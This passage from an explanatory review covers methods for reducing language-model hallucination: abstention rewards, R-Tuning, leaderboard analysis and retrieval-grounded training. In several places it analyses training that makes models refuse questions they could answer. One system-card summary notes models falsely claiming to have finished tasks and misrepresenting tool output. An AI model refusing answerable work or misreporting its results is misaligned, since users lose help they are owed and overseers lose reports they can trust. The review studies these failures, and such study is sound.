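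After training, errors on facts that the model knew fell from 22.8% to 16.9% of the problems, and correct answers rose from 66.3% to 72.2%. Errors from missing knowledge barely changed (3.8% to 3.2%). But these changes are relative to the untrained model, and ordinary GRPO accounts for most of the improvement on the standard benchmarks. On TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, the untrained Qwen3-4B-Instruct scored 45.9%, ordinary GRPO raised this to 54.5%, and training with the step scores raised it to 55.3%. On HaluEval, another test of factual errors, the figures were 65.0%, 69.8% and 71.1%. Mathematics scores also rose slightly, so this is one factuality reward that did not obviously harm other abilities, although training took about 40% longer.

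Hu and colleagues compared their method with FSPO, which scores each step against external knowledge. FSPO scored higher than their method on HaluEval (73.4%) but lower on TruthfulQA (49.1%). Scoring agreement between attempts, like other consistency scoring, cannot catch a mistake that the model makes every time.

### Rewards for abstaining

For short questions with one right answer, the main choice is what to do about "I don't know". *TruthRL* (2025) compares two rewards:

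| Answer | Two-way reward | Three-way reward |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | +1 | +1 |
| "I don't know" | −1 | 0 |
| Wrong | −1 | −1 |

Under the two-way reward, a guess never scores lower than an abstention. Suppose the model responds to a question four times, giving three wrong answers and abstaining once. All four responses score −1, so every advantage is zero and GRPO does nothing to encourage the abstention. Under the three-way reward, the abstention scores 0, which gives it an advantage of +1.73, against −0.58 for each wrong answer, so the model becomes more likely to abstain on that question.

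The same reward discourages abstention when the model can answer correctly. If two of the four answers are correct and two are abstentions, the correct ones get an advantage of +1 and the abstentions −1. In *TruthRL*, training with the three-way reward steadily increased abstention in one group of cases and reduced it in another.

The three-way reward uses the same scores that Kalai and colleagues propose for tests with a confidence threshold of 50%. A model that follows this threshold perfectly will still be wrong on almost half of the questions where its confidence is just over 50%, and it will withhold many correct answers where its confidence is just under 50%. A developer who wants fewer wrong answers can raise the penalty for them.

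## Fewer wrong answers or fewer answers

Training can reduce a model's wrong answers by giving it more knowledge, by making it better at choosing which questions to answer, or just by making it answer less often. Telling these changes apart requires one measurement in addition to the number of wrong answers.

### Splitting a fall in errors

For short questions, the number of wrong answers depends on two rates:

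wrong answers per question = attempt rate × (1 − precision)

In the earlier SimpleQA comparison, o4-mini attempted 99% of the questions and got 76% of those wrong, so it answered 75% of all the questions incorrectly (0.99 × 0.76). The newer figures for gpt-5-thinking-mini are 48% attempted and 54% of those wrong, or 26% of all the questions (0.48 × 0.54).

Precision can rise because a model has learned more or because it skips questions it would have got wrong. To separate the two, we need to know what share of all the questions the model would get right if it had to answer every one. Call this share *K*. A model that chose its questions at random would get a share *K* of them right, so any right answers beyond that come from choosing well:

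choice gain = right answers per question − attempt rate × *K*

wrong answers per question = attempt rate × (1 − *K*) − choice gain

Suppose a model answers all of 100 questions and gets 40 right and 60 wrong. After training, it would get 46 right if it had to answer everything, but it attempts only 70 and gets 42 right and 28 wrong. Its errors have fallen by 32:

- New knowledge cuts them from 60 to 54.
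- Skipping 30 questions at random would cut them further, to about 38.
- The model skips mostly questions it would have got wrong, which cuts them to 28.

Half of the improvement is therefore plain silence. The model also withholds four right answers, the difference between 46 and 42. (Taking the steps in another order changes the split slightly.)

*K* is harder to measure than the other rates because a model's abstentions hide it. *Can LLMs Refuse Questions They Do Not Know?* (2025) uses a second pass. When a model refuses a question, a new prompt forces it to answer, and a grader can then count how many of the refused questions it gets right. The experiments also vary how strongly the prompt encourages refusal. The attempt rate depends on both the model and the prompt, so a fair comparison before and after training has to keep the prompt the same.

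OpenAI's totals for gpt-5-thinking-mini do not include *K*. If we assume that the model knows as much as o4-mini, answering 48 questions chosen at random would have given about 12 right answers and 36 wrong ones. It actually got 22 right and 26 wrong. On that assumption, answering fewer questions accounts for about 39 of the 49 points by which the error rate fell, and choosing better which questions to answer accounts for the other 10.

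### Shorter and vaguer answers

The same arithmetic works for long answers if we count claims:

unsupported claims per answer = claims per answer × (1 − precision)

When Tian and colleagues trained Llama-2 on biographies with consistency scoring, unsupported claims fell from 5.2 to 2.1 per answer, but the answers also shrank from 17.4 claims to 13.4. At the old error rate of 29.9%, answers of the new length would have contained 4.0 unsupported claims. Shorter answers therefore account for 1.2 of the drop of 3.1, and higher precision accounts for the other 1.9. Supported claims also fell by about one per biography.

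Neither formula measures vagueness. A model that replaces "born on 3 July" with "born in the twentieth century" has still made one claim, and the new claim is almost certainly true. Precision rises even though the model has learned nothing and hasn't abstained. To detect this, a grader has to check how informative a claim is as well as whether it is true. Most of the graders described so far check only whether it is true.

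Developers can try to stop answers from shrinking by penalising short ones, but this can make answers less accurate. *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) compares several penalties. A direct penalty for making few claims led to longer answers late in training but reduced accuracy. Penalties based on a language model's judgment or on win rates gave more stable results, with shorter answers.

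### Teaching abstention by example

The most direct way to teach abstention is to show the model examples of it. In *R-Tuning*, Zhang, Diao and colleagues (2023) had a base model answer every training question once, then put the questions it got right in a "certain" set and the rest in an "uncertain" set. Each training example contained the question, the correct answer, and a prompt asking whether the model was sure, followed by "I am sure" for the certain set or "I am unsure" for the uncertain set.

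The model is still trained on correct answers to questions it could not answer, which Gekhman and colleagues found harmful after many passes. Zhang and colleagues used a single pass, which probably limits the harm. They also tried a variant that replaces the answer with an expression of uncertainty.

Another version, R-Tuning-U, needs no answer key to sort the questions. The model answers each question ten times, and the disagreement between its answers is

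*u* = −sum of *p* × ln *p* over the different answers

where *p* is the share of the ten attempts that gave a particular answer. Ten identical answers give *u* = 0, an even split between two answers gives 0.69, and ten different answers give 2.30. The half of the questions with the highest *u* get the label "unsure". This version generally did better than the original, although a fixed half is an odd choice for a model that knows, say, 80% of the answers.

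Zhang and colleagues report much higher accuracy on the questions that the models answered. That figure is precision, so it could be high even if the models declined many questions they would have answered correctly. Their other measure is high when a model is more confident in its right answers than in its wrong ones. On this measure, R-Tuning beat ordinary fine-tuning in 10 of 12 comparisons on two datasets, but six of the ten gains were smaller than one point out of 100. The three gains of more than ten points were all for the largest model, with 13 billion parameters.

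Later methods often state the rule in the prompt. *Utilize the Flow before Stepping into the Same River Twice* (2024), a successor to R-Tuning, uses a training prompt that includes an instruction to reply only with "I don't know" if the model does not know the answer. This may teach the model to obey the instruction rather than to recognise the limits of its knowledge. *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning* includes a test of this. Half of the training prompts included an instruction to say "I don't know" to unanswerable questions. When the researchers removed the instruction from every test prompt, accuracy on the unanswerable questions fell to zero. They recommend that developers put the instruction in the system prompt, the standing text that a model receives before a user's message.

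Later fine-tuning can also erode trained abstention, according to work by Kirichenko and colleagues cited in *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026). The 2026 paper traces a model's abstentions back to individual training examples and compares the effects of deleting those examples, giving them more weight and rewriting their responses.

### Rewarding "I don't know"

Reinforcement learning can make abstention depend on how the model performs during training. The usual reward in reasoning training gives 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else, so a guess can raise the reward but never lower it. *TIAR* (2026) describes a model trained this way as a good test taker. *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026) makes the same criticism of agents that search for evidence before they answer, and adds abstention as a separate way to finish.

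The simplest correction is the three-way reward from *TruthRL*, in which "I don't know" scores between a right answer and a wrong one. *KARL* (2026) identifies a weakness in combining this reward with GRPO, which scores each response relative to others for the same question. On a hard question, the responses are often all wrong answers or abstentions. If abstaining scores even slightly higher than a wrong answer, training then pushes the model towards abstaining.

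The size of the abstention reward hardly matters in such a group. In the *TruthRL* example, with three wrong answers at −1 and one abstention at 0, the abstention has an advantage of +1.73. Lowering its reward to −0.9 leaves the advantage at +1.73, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which shrinks in proportion to the gap between the rewards. A developer who lowers the reward to make the model abstain less often would see no change on these questions.

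The size of the abstention reward matters when a group also contains a right answer. If a group has one right answer scored +1, two wrong answers scored −1 and one abstention, the abstention gets a positive advantage only if it scores above −1/3, the average of the other three. This may explain why *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) found that the abstention reward controls the balance between accuracy and errors. Moderate rewards reduced wrong answers without a severe loss of accuracy, particularly in larger models.

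If the model starts abstaining every time, all the rewards in a group are equal and learning stops, so the model keeps abstaining even on questions it could have answered. *KARL* tries to prevent this by basing the reward on an estimate of which questions the model can answer, and by training in two stages. The first stage explores where those limits are, and the second adjusts when the model abstains. *TIAR* also adapts to the difficulty of each question, so the developer does not have to set an acceptable level of risk by hand.

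### The hallucination tax

Reasoning training can make a model less likely to abstain from unanswerable questions. In *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, Shi, Zhao and Song (2025) trained four small open models with reinforcement learning on about 40,000 competition mathematics problems, rewarding correct answers, and then tested them on questions that have no answer. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct refused 30% of the unanswerable problems in the UMWP set before training and 8% after. Refusals fell in all four models and on all three sets of unanswerable questions.

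To restore refusals, Shi and colleagues had the model o3-mini make solvable problems unsolvable, for example by deleting a necessary fact or making it ambiguous. In one problem, someone erases a number from a row of consecutive whole numbers starting with 1, and the rest average 35 7/17. The altered version omits that the row starts with 1, so many answers fit. A model with ordinary reasoning training assumed that there were 18 numbers and answered 37. A model that had trained on some unsolvable problems recognized that a fact was missing and replied "I don't know".

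In the new training, the model earned 1 point for correctly answering a solvable problem or for saying "I don't know" to an unsolvable one, and 0 otherwise. The table shows the results when unsolvable problems replaced 10% of the training data. SelfAware is a set of factual questions that nobody can answer, such as where all aliens are located. The accuracy columns show simple averages of the published results on five tests of solvable problems, almost all of them mathematical.

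| Model | UMWP refusals, ordinary training | UMWP refusals, 10% unsolvable | SelfAware refusals, ordinary training | SelfAware refusals, 10% unsolvable | Accuracy, ordinary training | Accuracy, 10% unsolvable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1% | 81% | 1% | 94% | 53% | 50% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 8% | 85% | 9% | 99% | 53% | 50% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0% | 79% | 1% | 70% | 34% | 32% |
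| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0% | 4% | 16% | 35% | 49% | 47% |

Three of the models learned to refuse and lost two to four percentage points of accuracy. The smallest model needed a larger share of unsolvable problems in training, and refused about 90% of the time when that share was 30%. When the share was 50%, most models refused more often, but Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy fell from about 55% to 45% and Llama's from 36% to 25%.

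Training on mathematics also raised refusals on SelfAware, where Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct refused 99% of the questions. Shi and colleagues conclude that the models learned to reason about the limits of their own knowledge. The experiment does not establish this, because a model that had learned to refuse nearly every factual question would get the same score, and the tests included no ordinary factual questions with known answers.

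Recognising a faulty question is also a different skill from recognising one's own ignorance. On a solvable problem that the model cannot solve, "I don't know" and a wrong answer receive the same reward. The reward may still encourage refusal indirectly. If the model cannot tell whether a problem is one of the 10% without a solution, the expected reward is 0.10 for refusing and 0.90 times its chance of being right for answering. Refusing therefore has the higher expected reward when that chance is below 11%, which could account for some of the lost accuracy on hard problems. Faulty training data may account for more. Two of the researchers checked a sample of o3-mini's altered problems and found that only 87% were valid.

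### Right answers lost to abstention

When a model abstains to avoid wrong answers, the number of right answers it also withholds depends on how well its confidence separates right from wrong. Yona, Geva and Matias (2026), in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, call this ability discrimination and argue that it differs from calibration. A model that is right 60% of the time and reports 60% confidence in every answer is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence is useless for deciding which answers to withhold.

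A common measure of discrimination is AUROC, the probability that the model was more confident in a randomly chosen right answer than in a randomly chosen wrong one. A score of 1 is perfect, and 0.5 is no better than chance. Published results for factual questions mostly lie between 0.70 and 0.85. One study that Yona and colleagues cite found an average of 0.79 over 30 combinations of model and task, and another found only 0.68–0.72 for GPT-4o-mini's biographies.

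Yona and colleagues simulated a well-calibrated model with an error rate of 25% and an AUROC of 0.71. To reduce the error rate to 5%, the model had to withhold 52% of its right answers. If both error rates are shares of all questions, the model starts with 75 right answers and 25 wrong ones out of 100. It ends with 36 right, 5 wrong and 59 abstentions, losing 39 right answers to avoid 20 wrong ones. With an AUROC of 0.85, it would lose about 28% of its right answers, and the loss would drop below 5% only with an AUROC above 0.95.

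This result comes from a simulation, but actual models show a similar pattern on SimpleQA Verified. Most of the strongest models tested rarely refused to answer and made many errors. The models that made fewer errors refused much more often and gave fewer right answers. No model had both high accuracy and high precision.

Yona and colleagues therefore suspect that most progress on closed-book questions has come from giving models more facts, and that models have become little better at recognizing what they don't know. They ask researchers to publish the whole curve of right answers against errors. A single point cannot show whether a method has improved the trade-off or only made the model more cautious.

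### AA-Omniscience

AA-Omniscience, a widely used leaderboard from the testing company Artificial Analysis, measures both whether models answer correctly and whether they hold back when unsure. It began in 2025 with 6,000 questions on 42 topics in areas such as law, health, business and software engineering. Jackson and colleagues used an automated agent to write the questions from authoritative sources and filter out those that were too easy or ambiguous. Models answer without tools and are told to answer only if confident.

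A grading model sorts the replies into four groups. One question asks for the energy content of a type of coke, to one decimal place, in million Btu per short ton. "24.8" is correct, "25" is partly correct and "28.0" is incorrect, while a reply that expresses uncertainty without giving a value counts as not attempted. The main score, first called the Omniscience Index and now the net score, is

100 × (correct − incorrect) / all questions

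AA-Omniscience gives partly correct answers and abstentions a score of 0. Its separate hallucination rate is the number of incorrect answers divided by the number of all answers that were not fully correct. A model can therefore improve both its score and its hallucination rate by rounding a doubtful number instead of getting the last digit wrong. AA-Omniscience is one of the few tests with a separate category for vague answers, though the leaderboard's headline figures combine them with abstentions.

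The two scores can give very different impressions of a model. In the original results, Claude 4.5 Haiku had a hallucination rate of only 26%. That rate applies to the 84% of questions it didn't answer correctly, so it gave wrong answers to about 22% of all questions and right answers to 16%. A model that abstained on every question would have had a net score of 0 and come fourth out of 36, but even the most cautious model tested attempted 42% of the questions.

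In October 2026, Artificial Analysis released a new version without the questions that had become too easy. According to Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had the highest net score on 1 November, at 54, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 at 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 at 46. Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, at 68%. The net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so Fable 5.1 must have answered 22% of the questions wrongly (68 − 46).

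Carbon's accuracy follows from its net score and its hallucination rate of 11%. If *c* is the percentage of correct answers, the percentage of wrong ones is 0.11 × (100 − *c*), so

*c* − 0.11 × (100 − *c*) = 54

This gives *c* ≈ 59 and about 5% wrong. The published scores are whole numbers, so the figures in the table could be off by about a point.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Partly right or abstained | Net score | Hallucination rate | Wrong, as a share of right and wrong answers |
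|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68% | 22% | 10% | 46 | 69% | 24% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 59% | 5% | 37% | 54 | 11% | 7% |

Fable 5.1 gives about nine more right answers per hundred questions than Carbon, but also 17 or 18 more wrong ones. Carbon looks better if a wrong answer does as much harm as a right one does good. Fable 5.1 may be more useful if the user can easily check its answers.

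Carbon's result also suggests that some models are better than the simulated model at choosing which questions to answer. Suppose Carbon would get 68% right, the same as Fable 5.1, if it had to answer every question. Per 100 questions, abstaining would then have lost it about 9 right answers and prevented about 27 wrong ones, or three errors avoided for each right answer lost. The simulated model lost about two right answers for each error it avoided. But Carbon's true figure is unknown. If it is 80%, abstaining lost 21 right answers and prevented 15 wrong ones.

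A model can have a very low hallucination rate and still get a mediocre net score. Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest rate on the new version, 4%, but was not among the top three on net score. Its net score was therefore no higher than 46, so it answered at most about half of the questions correctly. On the older version in September 2026, Artificial Analysis listed MiniCPM5-1B first, with a hallucination rate of 1%. Its name suggests that it has only about a billion parameters, and its rate is most likely so low because it declines to answer almost everything. By contrast, Claude Fable 5, the predecessor of Fable 5.1, came first on both accuracy and the combined index but, as *Behold Mythos!* reports, only 15th when models were ranked by how rarely they hallucinate.

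On Jackson and colleagues' leaderboard in April 2026, GPT-5.5 had the highest accuracy on the older version, at 57%, with an index of 20. It therefore gave wrong answers to 37% of the questions, which is 86% of the 43% it did not answer correctly. This 86% hallucination rate is not directly comparable with Carbon's 11% because the set of questions has changed. Removing questions that almost every model gets right should affect accuracy more than the hallucination rate, so the change probably doesn't explain the whole gap, but a fair comparison would require testing both models on the same version.

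Kalai and colleagues complained that tests with a penalty for wrong answers rarely appear on the leaderboards that developers care about. AA-Omniscience is a partial exception, since it is one of nine tests in Artificial Analysis' main index of model ability, according to the company's *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. Its net score subtracts as much for a wrong answer as it adds for a right one, so answering raises a model's expected score only when the model is more than 50% confident.

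### A Claude model that abstains less

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are the same model with different safeguards, reports a net AA-Omniscience score of 0.57 for Mythos 5.1, or 57 on the leaderboard's scale. Anthropic tested the model on the public questions before the new version came out, so the score need not match the 46 for Fable 5.1.

Mythos 5.1 abstained less often than its predecessor, Mythos 5, and gave both more right answers and more wrong ones. Its net score (right answers minus wrong ones) was slightly lower, but the difference was within the margin of error, and both models scored higher than any other Claude model. Since the net score hardly changed, the extra answers must have been right about half the time overall. If the score deducted three points for each wrong answer instead of one, Mythos 5.1 would score clearly worse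 than Mythos 5.

Other measures of hallucination improved. In Anthropic's automated behavioural tests, Mythos 5.1 was significantly less likely than earlier models to misrepresent the contents of files, the output of tools or what the user had said. It also claimed less often to have finished tasks when it had not. Describing the model as hallucinating less would be accurate for those tests, but Mythos 5.1 still gives more wrong answers from memory than Mythos 5 does.

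### Giving uncertain answers with a warning

Yona and colleagues argue that models should not have to choose between a confident answer and none. They propose reserving the word "hallucination" for confident errors and having models express doubt when they are unsure. A person asked for a colleague's birthday might say "June, I think". If that is wrong, it does much less harm than a wrong date stated confidently.

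The doubt a model expresses has to match its uncertainty about each answer. Yona and colleagues call this faithful uncertainty, and they judge a model's uncertainty by whether it would give a conflicting answer if asked again. Suppose a model is 90% confident in 50 answers and 60% confident in another 50, and both levels are accurate, so it gets 45 of the first group right and 30 of the second. If it says "I'm 75% sure" every time, it is calibrated overall, but the reader cannot tell the groups apart. If it abstains on the second group, the reader loses 30 right answers to avoid 20 wrong ones. If it answers everything but adds a warning to the second group, the reader gets all 75 right answers and knows which answers to check.

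The main argument that this is feasible is that the model needs to report only its own state, which includes whether it would repeat an answer, and not whether the answer is true of the outside world. The same ability, which they call metacognition, would help a model with search tools decide when to look something up and how far to trust what it finds.

Current models are poor at expressing how uncertain they are, and training them to do it is difficult. Fine-tuning examples have fixed labels, but the right amount of doubt changes as the model learns. An example that trains the model to express doubt about a fact becomes misleading once the model can reliably get that fact right. Post-training also tends to make models overconfident. And a model could learn to hedge whenever a question mentions an obscure name, without using its own uncertainty.

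Some people object that users prefer decisive answers and that constant hedging makes an assistant look incompetent. Yona and colleagues reply that a model can express doubt about just a single date or line of code, and that their proposal doesn't cover creative work. This addresses the objection about constant hedging better than the one about users' preferences. If people rate confident answers higher, training on their ratings will keep removing the hedges.

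Another objection is that researchers should keep trying to improve discrimination, because a model may contain better information about truth than current methods can extract. Yona and colleagues consider this work valuable but doubt that a single signal of truth exists for every obscure fact. The TrapQA experiments give the objection some support for one type of error. For many of the questions they got wrong, the models answered correctly when asked about each of the two decisive facts separately, so they contained the information needed to catch the mistake.

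The proposal also changes what counts as an error. A model that adds "I think" to all its doubtful answers would hallucinate less under the new definition while making just as many false statements. This helps readers who notice the warning and act on it, but not those who copy only the answer into a form. It also doesn't help with errors that the model repeats consistently. Yona and colleagues call these honest mistakes and accept that only more knowledge can remove them.

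Current tests give developers little reason to make models express doubt in their answers. A grader that sorts replies into right, wrong and not attempted has no category for "probably 15 June", and will most likely mark it wrong if the date is incorrect. A suitable test would have to compare the doubt a model expresses with how often it contradicts itself, and also check how often its answers are right.

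### Confessing errors afterwards

A model could also answer normally and then report its mistakes when asked. Joglekar and colleagues (2025) trained models to confess in this way. According to Yona and colleagues, the models learned to confess to intentional violations of safety rules, but this ability did not carry over to hallucinations.

Yona and colleagues see this as evidence that models have a limited ability to tell their right answers from their wrong ones. Training can teach a model to disclose that it deliberately broke a rule, because the model has information about what it did. But a model that gives a false birthday may have no internal sign that the date is wrong, and so nothing to disclose. This explanation fits errors about facts a model never learned better than it fits the TrapQA errors, which a model might well catch if it rechecked its answer.

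Even a successful confession would leave the number of wrong answers unchanged, because it comes after the answer. It could show users which answers to distrust, but only if the model can tell its right answers from its wrong ones, which it also needs to do to abstain well. If a model confessed to every answer, it would flag all its errors, but users still couldn't tell which answers were wrong.

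## Training models to answer from retrieved documents

A model can also answer from retrieved documents instead of relying on what it learned in training. In retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG, a search system finds the passages in a collection of documents that seem closest in meaning to the user's question and adds them to the prompt. The collection may be the whole web or one company's manuals. The model then writes an answer grounded in those passages, often with citations. RAG works without further training because most models will use text in the prompt when asked to. Fine-tuning can make them use it more reliably and teach them to handle unhelpful passages.

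Supplying the right profiles removed nearly all the errors in the TrapQA experiments. But a working system has to find its own documents, and it can fail in three ways:

- The search finds the wrong document.
- The search finds the right document, but the model ignores it.
- The model cites the right document for something it does not say.

Suppose an employee asks an assistant how much parental leave the company offers. The search may return a policy that expired three years ago. Even if it returns the current policy, the model may give a figure it learned in training about other companies. Or the model may give the right figure but add that part-time staff get the same amount, citing the policy for a claim it doesn't contain.

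If each of the three stages works 90% of the time, independently of the others, only 73% of answers are right (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9). Perfect training of the model that writes the answers would raise this to 90%. The search would still fail in the other 10% of cases, although a well-trained model could at least decline to answer when the documents don't help.

### RAFT

Tianjun Zhang, Patil and colleagues (2024) proposed one of the best-known recipes in *RAFT*, short for retrieval-augmented fine-tuning. It prepares a model for questions about one particular collection of documents:

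1. The developer collects questions about the documents and notes which document answers each one.
2. Each question gets several distracting documents, usually four, which come from the same collection but do not contain the answer.
3. For a chosen share of the questions, the relevant document stays in the prompt among the distractors. For the rest, the developer removes it, so that only distractors remain.
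4. A stronger model writes the target answer, which quotes the relevant passage word for word, reasons from it and ends with a short conclusion.
5. The model learns to produce these answers through supervised fine-tuning.

The distractors teach the model to pick out the useful passage. The quotations require it to show which text it relies on, which should discourage it from ignoring the document.

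When the relevant document is missing, the target is still the correct answer, not "I don't know", so the model has to memorise the fact. This makes sense if users will ask about the same collection, because the model can answer even when the search fails. But it also trains the model to give answers that nothing in the prompt supports, which a grounded system is supposed to avoid. Many of these facts will also be new to the model, and Gekhman and colleagues' results suggest that training on new facts can make a model hallucinate more. The best proportion of training questions to pair with the relevant document ranged from 40% to 100%, depending on the dataset.

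The table gives the percentage of questions that Llama-2 7B answered correctly. PubMedQA covers medical research, and HotpotQA questions require facts from two Wikipedia articles. In the other three tests, the model must give the right command from a software library.

| Test | Documents, no fine-tuning | Ordinary fine-tuning, no documents | Ordinary fine-tuning, documents added at test | RAFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
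| PubMedQA | 58.8% | 59.7% | 71.6% | 73.3% |
| HotpotQA | 0.03% | 6.4% | 4.4% | 35.3% |
| Hugging Face | 26.4% | 61.1% | 42.6% | 74.0% |
| Torch Hub | 8.6% | 84.9% | 82.8% | 85.0% |
| TensorFlow Hub | 43.1% | 86.6% | 60.3% | 86.9% |

The first column exaggerates the benefit of training. The model scored 0.03% on HotpotQA because it had not learned to answer in the short form that the test expects, and any fine-tuning on similar questions would help with that. The low score does not mean that the model was unable to read the articles.

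The comparison with ordinary fine-tuning is fairer. On TensorFlow Hub, adding documents to a model that had learned to answer without them reduced its accuracy from 86.6% to 60.3%. RAFT prevented this loss but scored no better than the ordinary fine-tuned model did without documents. On HotpotQA and Hugging Face, RAFT scored much higher than the fine-tuned model did either with or without documents. It still got almost two thirds of the HotpotQA questions wrong, and GPT-3.5 did better there (41.5%) with documents and no special training.

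Reasoning with quotations accounted for much of the gain on some tests. Without it, accuracy fell from 35.3% to 25.6% on HotpotQA and from 74.0% to 59.1% on Hugging Face, though it rose slightly on Torch Hub. These figures measure only the share of correct answers, so they do not separate wrong answers from abstentions.

### Self-RAG

RAFT always puts documents in the prompt. In *Self-RAG* (2023), Asai, Wu and colleagues trained a model to decide when to search and to assess what it finds. The model does this by writing special marks into its text that record whether a search would help, whether a passage is relevant, whether the passage supports the sentence fully, partly or not at all, and how useful the answer is on a scale from 1 to 5.

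Training has two stages. In the first, GPT-4 labels several thousand examples of each kind of mark, and a smaller model, the critic, learns to imitate the labels. In the second, the critic goes through about 150,000 questions and answers and inserts marks and retrieved passages where they belong. Llama-2 then learns to predict the next word of this annotated text, except within the retrieved passages. The trained model writes the marks itself, so it no longer needs the critic.

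To answer a question, the model works through one segment at a time, usually a sentence:

1. It writes a mark that says whether to search.
2. If the mark says yes, the system retrieves several passages, and the model drafts a separate continuation from each.
3. The model marks each draft for relevance, support and usefulness.
4. The system keeps the drafts with the best scores and goes on to the next segment.

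The score of a draft is

score = probability of the draft + relevance + support + 0.5 × usefulness

where

support = (P(full) + 0.5 × P(partial)) / (P(full) + P(partial) + P(none))

Each P is the probability the model gives to that mark. If it gives 0.6 to full support, 0.3 to partial support and 0.1 to none, the support score is 0.75. A developer can give support more weight without retraining the model. In the experiments, this made the citations more accurate but the text less fluent.

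When Llama-2 7B wrote biographies from memory, Wikipedia did not support 55.5% of its claims. Adding retrieval alone reduced this to 22.0%, and adding Self-RAG's training as well reduced it to 18.8%. Retrieval therefore accounts for about nine tenths of the improvement.

The training made far more difference to citations. On ASQA, a set of ambiguous questions that need long answers, only 2.9% of the untrained model's citations supported their sentences. With Self-RAG, 66.9% did. The untrained model scored so low partly because it had never learned to cite. The trained model's failures are more informative, because a third of its citations still didn't support their sentences even though it had assessed the support for every draft. The same model writes and judges each sentence, so when it misreads a passage, it is likely to approve the resulting sentence.

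### Citations and refusals

A citation is most useful when the model bases what it writes on the cited source. People often write the claim first and look for a citation afterwards. Maxim Topaz, a researcher at the Columbia School of Nursing, explains in CBS News' *AI is fabricating citations in biomedical studies, researchers find* that invented references tend to appear when authors ask an AI tool for that citation. An app he was using to polish his own paper inserted an invented reference, and several rounds of peer review missed it.

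*Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* (Menick, Trebacz and colleagues, 2022) describes GopherCite, a model trained to give evidence with its answers. GopherCite had to quote a web page word for word, and it could not invent a quotation because software checked that the words came from the page. Its training used human comparisons of answers, first for supervised fine-tuning and then for reinforcement learning. Human raters judged 80% of its answers to a set of factual search questions to be both plausible and supported by their quotations.

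When GopherCite declined to answer the third of questions on which it was least confident, the share of its answers that were good rose from 80% to 90%. Per hundred questions, it gave about 60 good answers, 7 bad ones and 33 refusals, instead of 80 good answers and 20 bad ones. Declining therefore removed about 20 good answers along with 13 bad ones, roughly the same trade-off as in Yona and colleagues' simulation of closed-book answers.

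An answer can be supported by its source and still be false. When asked what drinking Red Bull gives you, GopherCite answered "wings" and supported this with a genuine quotation of the slogan. A system trained only to match its sources will repeat their mistakes and jokes as fact.

GopherCite refused when its overall confidence in an answer was low. A grounded system can apply a stricter test and refuse unless the supplied documents contain the answer. *Measuring and Enhancing Trustworthiness of LLMs in RAG* (Song, Sim and colleagues, 2024) introduces Trust-Align, a method that trains models to do this. When the documents contain the answer, the preferred response gives it with citations. When they do not, the preferred response is a refusal, even if the model could answer correctly without them. RAFT does the opposite in that case and trains the model to answer.

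Trust-Align then applies direct preference optimisation to about 19,000 pairs. The rejected responses have faults such as a wrong answer, an answer where the model should have refused, a needless refusal, superfluous citations or citations that do not support the text. A model trained only on the faults other than needless refusal could learn to avoid them by refusing everything. Nearly all the models that Song and colleagues trained did substantially better than the baselines on a combined score for answers, refusals and citations. A model can raise that score by improving any one of the three, so the score cannot be read as an error rate.

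Whether RAFT's rule or Trust-Align's is better depends on the user. Someone who asks a chatbot for the capital of France will be annoyed if it refuses because the search returned nothing useful. A lawyer or a doctor may prefer the refusal, since an answer from memory in a document-based tool looks as if it came from the documents.

### Rewards for faithfulness

Reinforcement learning can also reward a model for staying close to a supplied text. In HARPO, Yu and colleagues combined such a reward with one for good writing. In *Stop Rewarding Hallucinated Steps*, Nie, Deng and colleagues (2026) rewarded models for staying close to the text in the reasoning that comes before an answer. They worked with reasoning models small enough to run on a phone and with five question sets in which each question comes with a passage containing the evidence.

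An answer can be right even when the reasoning misreads the passage. On questions about news articles, a judge found 67% of the answers from a 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model faithful to the article, but only 6% of its chains of reasoning were free of unfaithful sentences. Many of those sentences had little to do with the answer, and when the researchers counted only the steps that mattered to it, 39% of the chains had no unfaithful sentences. The model must sometimes have ignored the passage and relied on memory or a shortcut, which a reward for the final answer alone would reinforce.

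To test whether the bad steps do any harm, Nie and colleagues had GPT-5.2 turn them into new questions. The DeepSeek model answered 59% of these unfaithfully, and Qwen3-1.7B 49%. The true rates are probably lower, because the researchers tried five candidate questions for each case, asked each one five times and kept the one that caused the most errors.

Their method, FaithRL, uses an automatic checker called HHEM-2.1 to compare every sentence of the reasoning with the passage. When it finds an unfaithful sentence, it cuts the reasoning off just before that point and has the model continue again from there. The two versions share a beginning and differ only afterwards. If the original attempt earns a reward *R* and the new one earns *R*′, the effect is the same as giving

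- (*R* + *R*′)/2 to the shared beginning,
- −(*R*′ − *R*)/2 to the original continuation, in addition,
- +(*R*′ − *R*)/2 to the new continuation, in addition.

Suppose the original attempt gets a reward of 0.2 and the new one gets 0.8. The shared steps get the average, 0.5, while the unfaithful continuation loses 0.3 and the new continuation gains 0.3. Training can discourage the unfaithful continuation without discouraging the sound steps before it, which ordinary GRPO cannot do.

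FaithRL also scores sentences directly. When the final answer is correct, each reasoning sentence gets +1 if it is faithful and −1 if it is not. When the final answer is wrong, every part of the response gets the same reward, based on the answer, so faithful sentences cannot make up for a wrong result. An extra penalty is meant to stop the model from earning points with sentences that add no information, similar to the padding the Baichuan team tried to prevent.

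The table shows the DeepSeek model's averages over the five tests. Accuracy is an F1 score, which measures how much the answer's words overlap with those of the reference answer.

| Training | Answers not faithful to the passage | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 33.8% | 44.9 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 30.3% | 47.3 |
| Imitating a larger model | 26.9% | 51.9 |
| FSPO (step scores averaged) | 30.5% | 54.2 |
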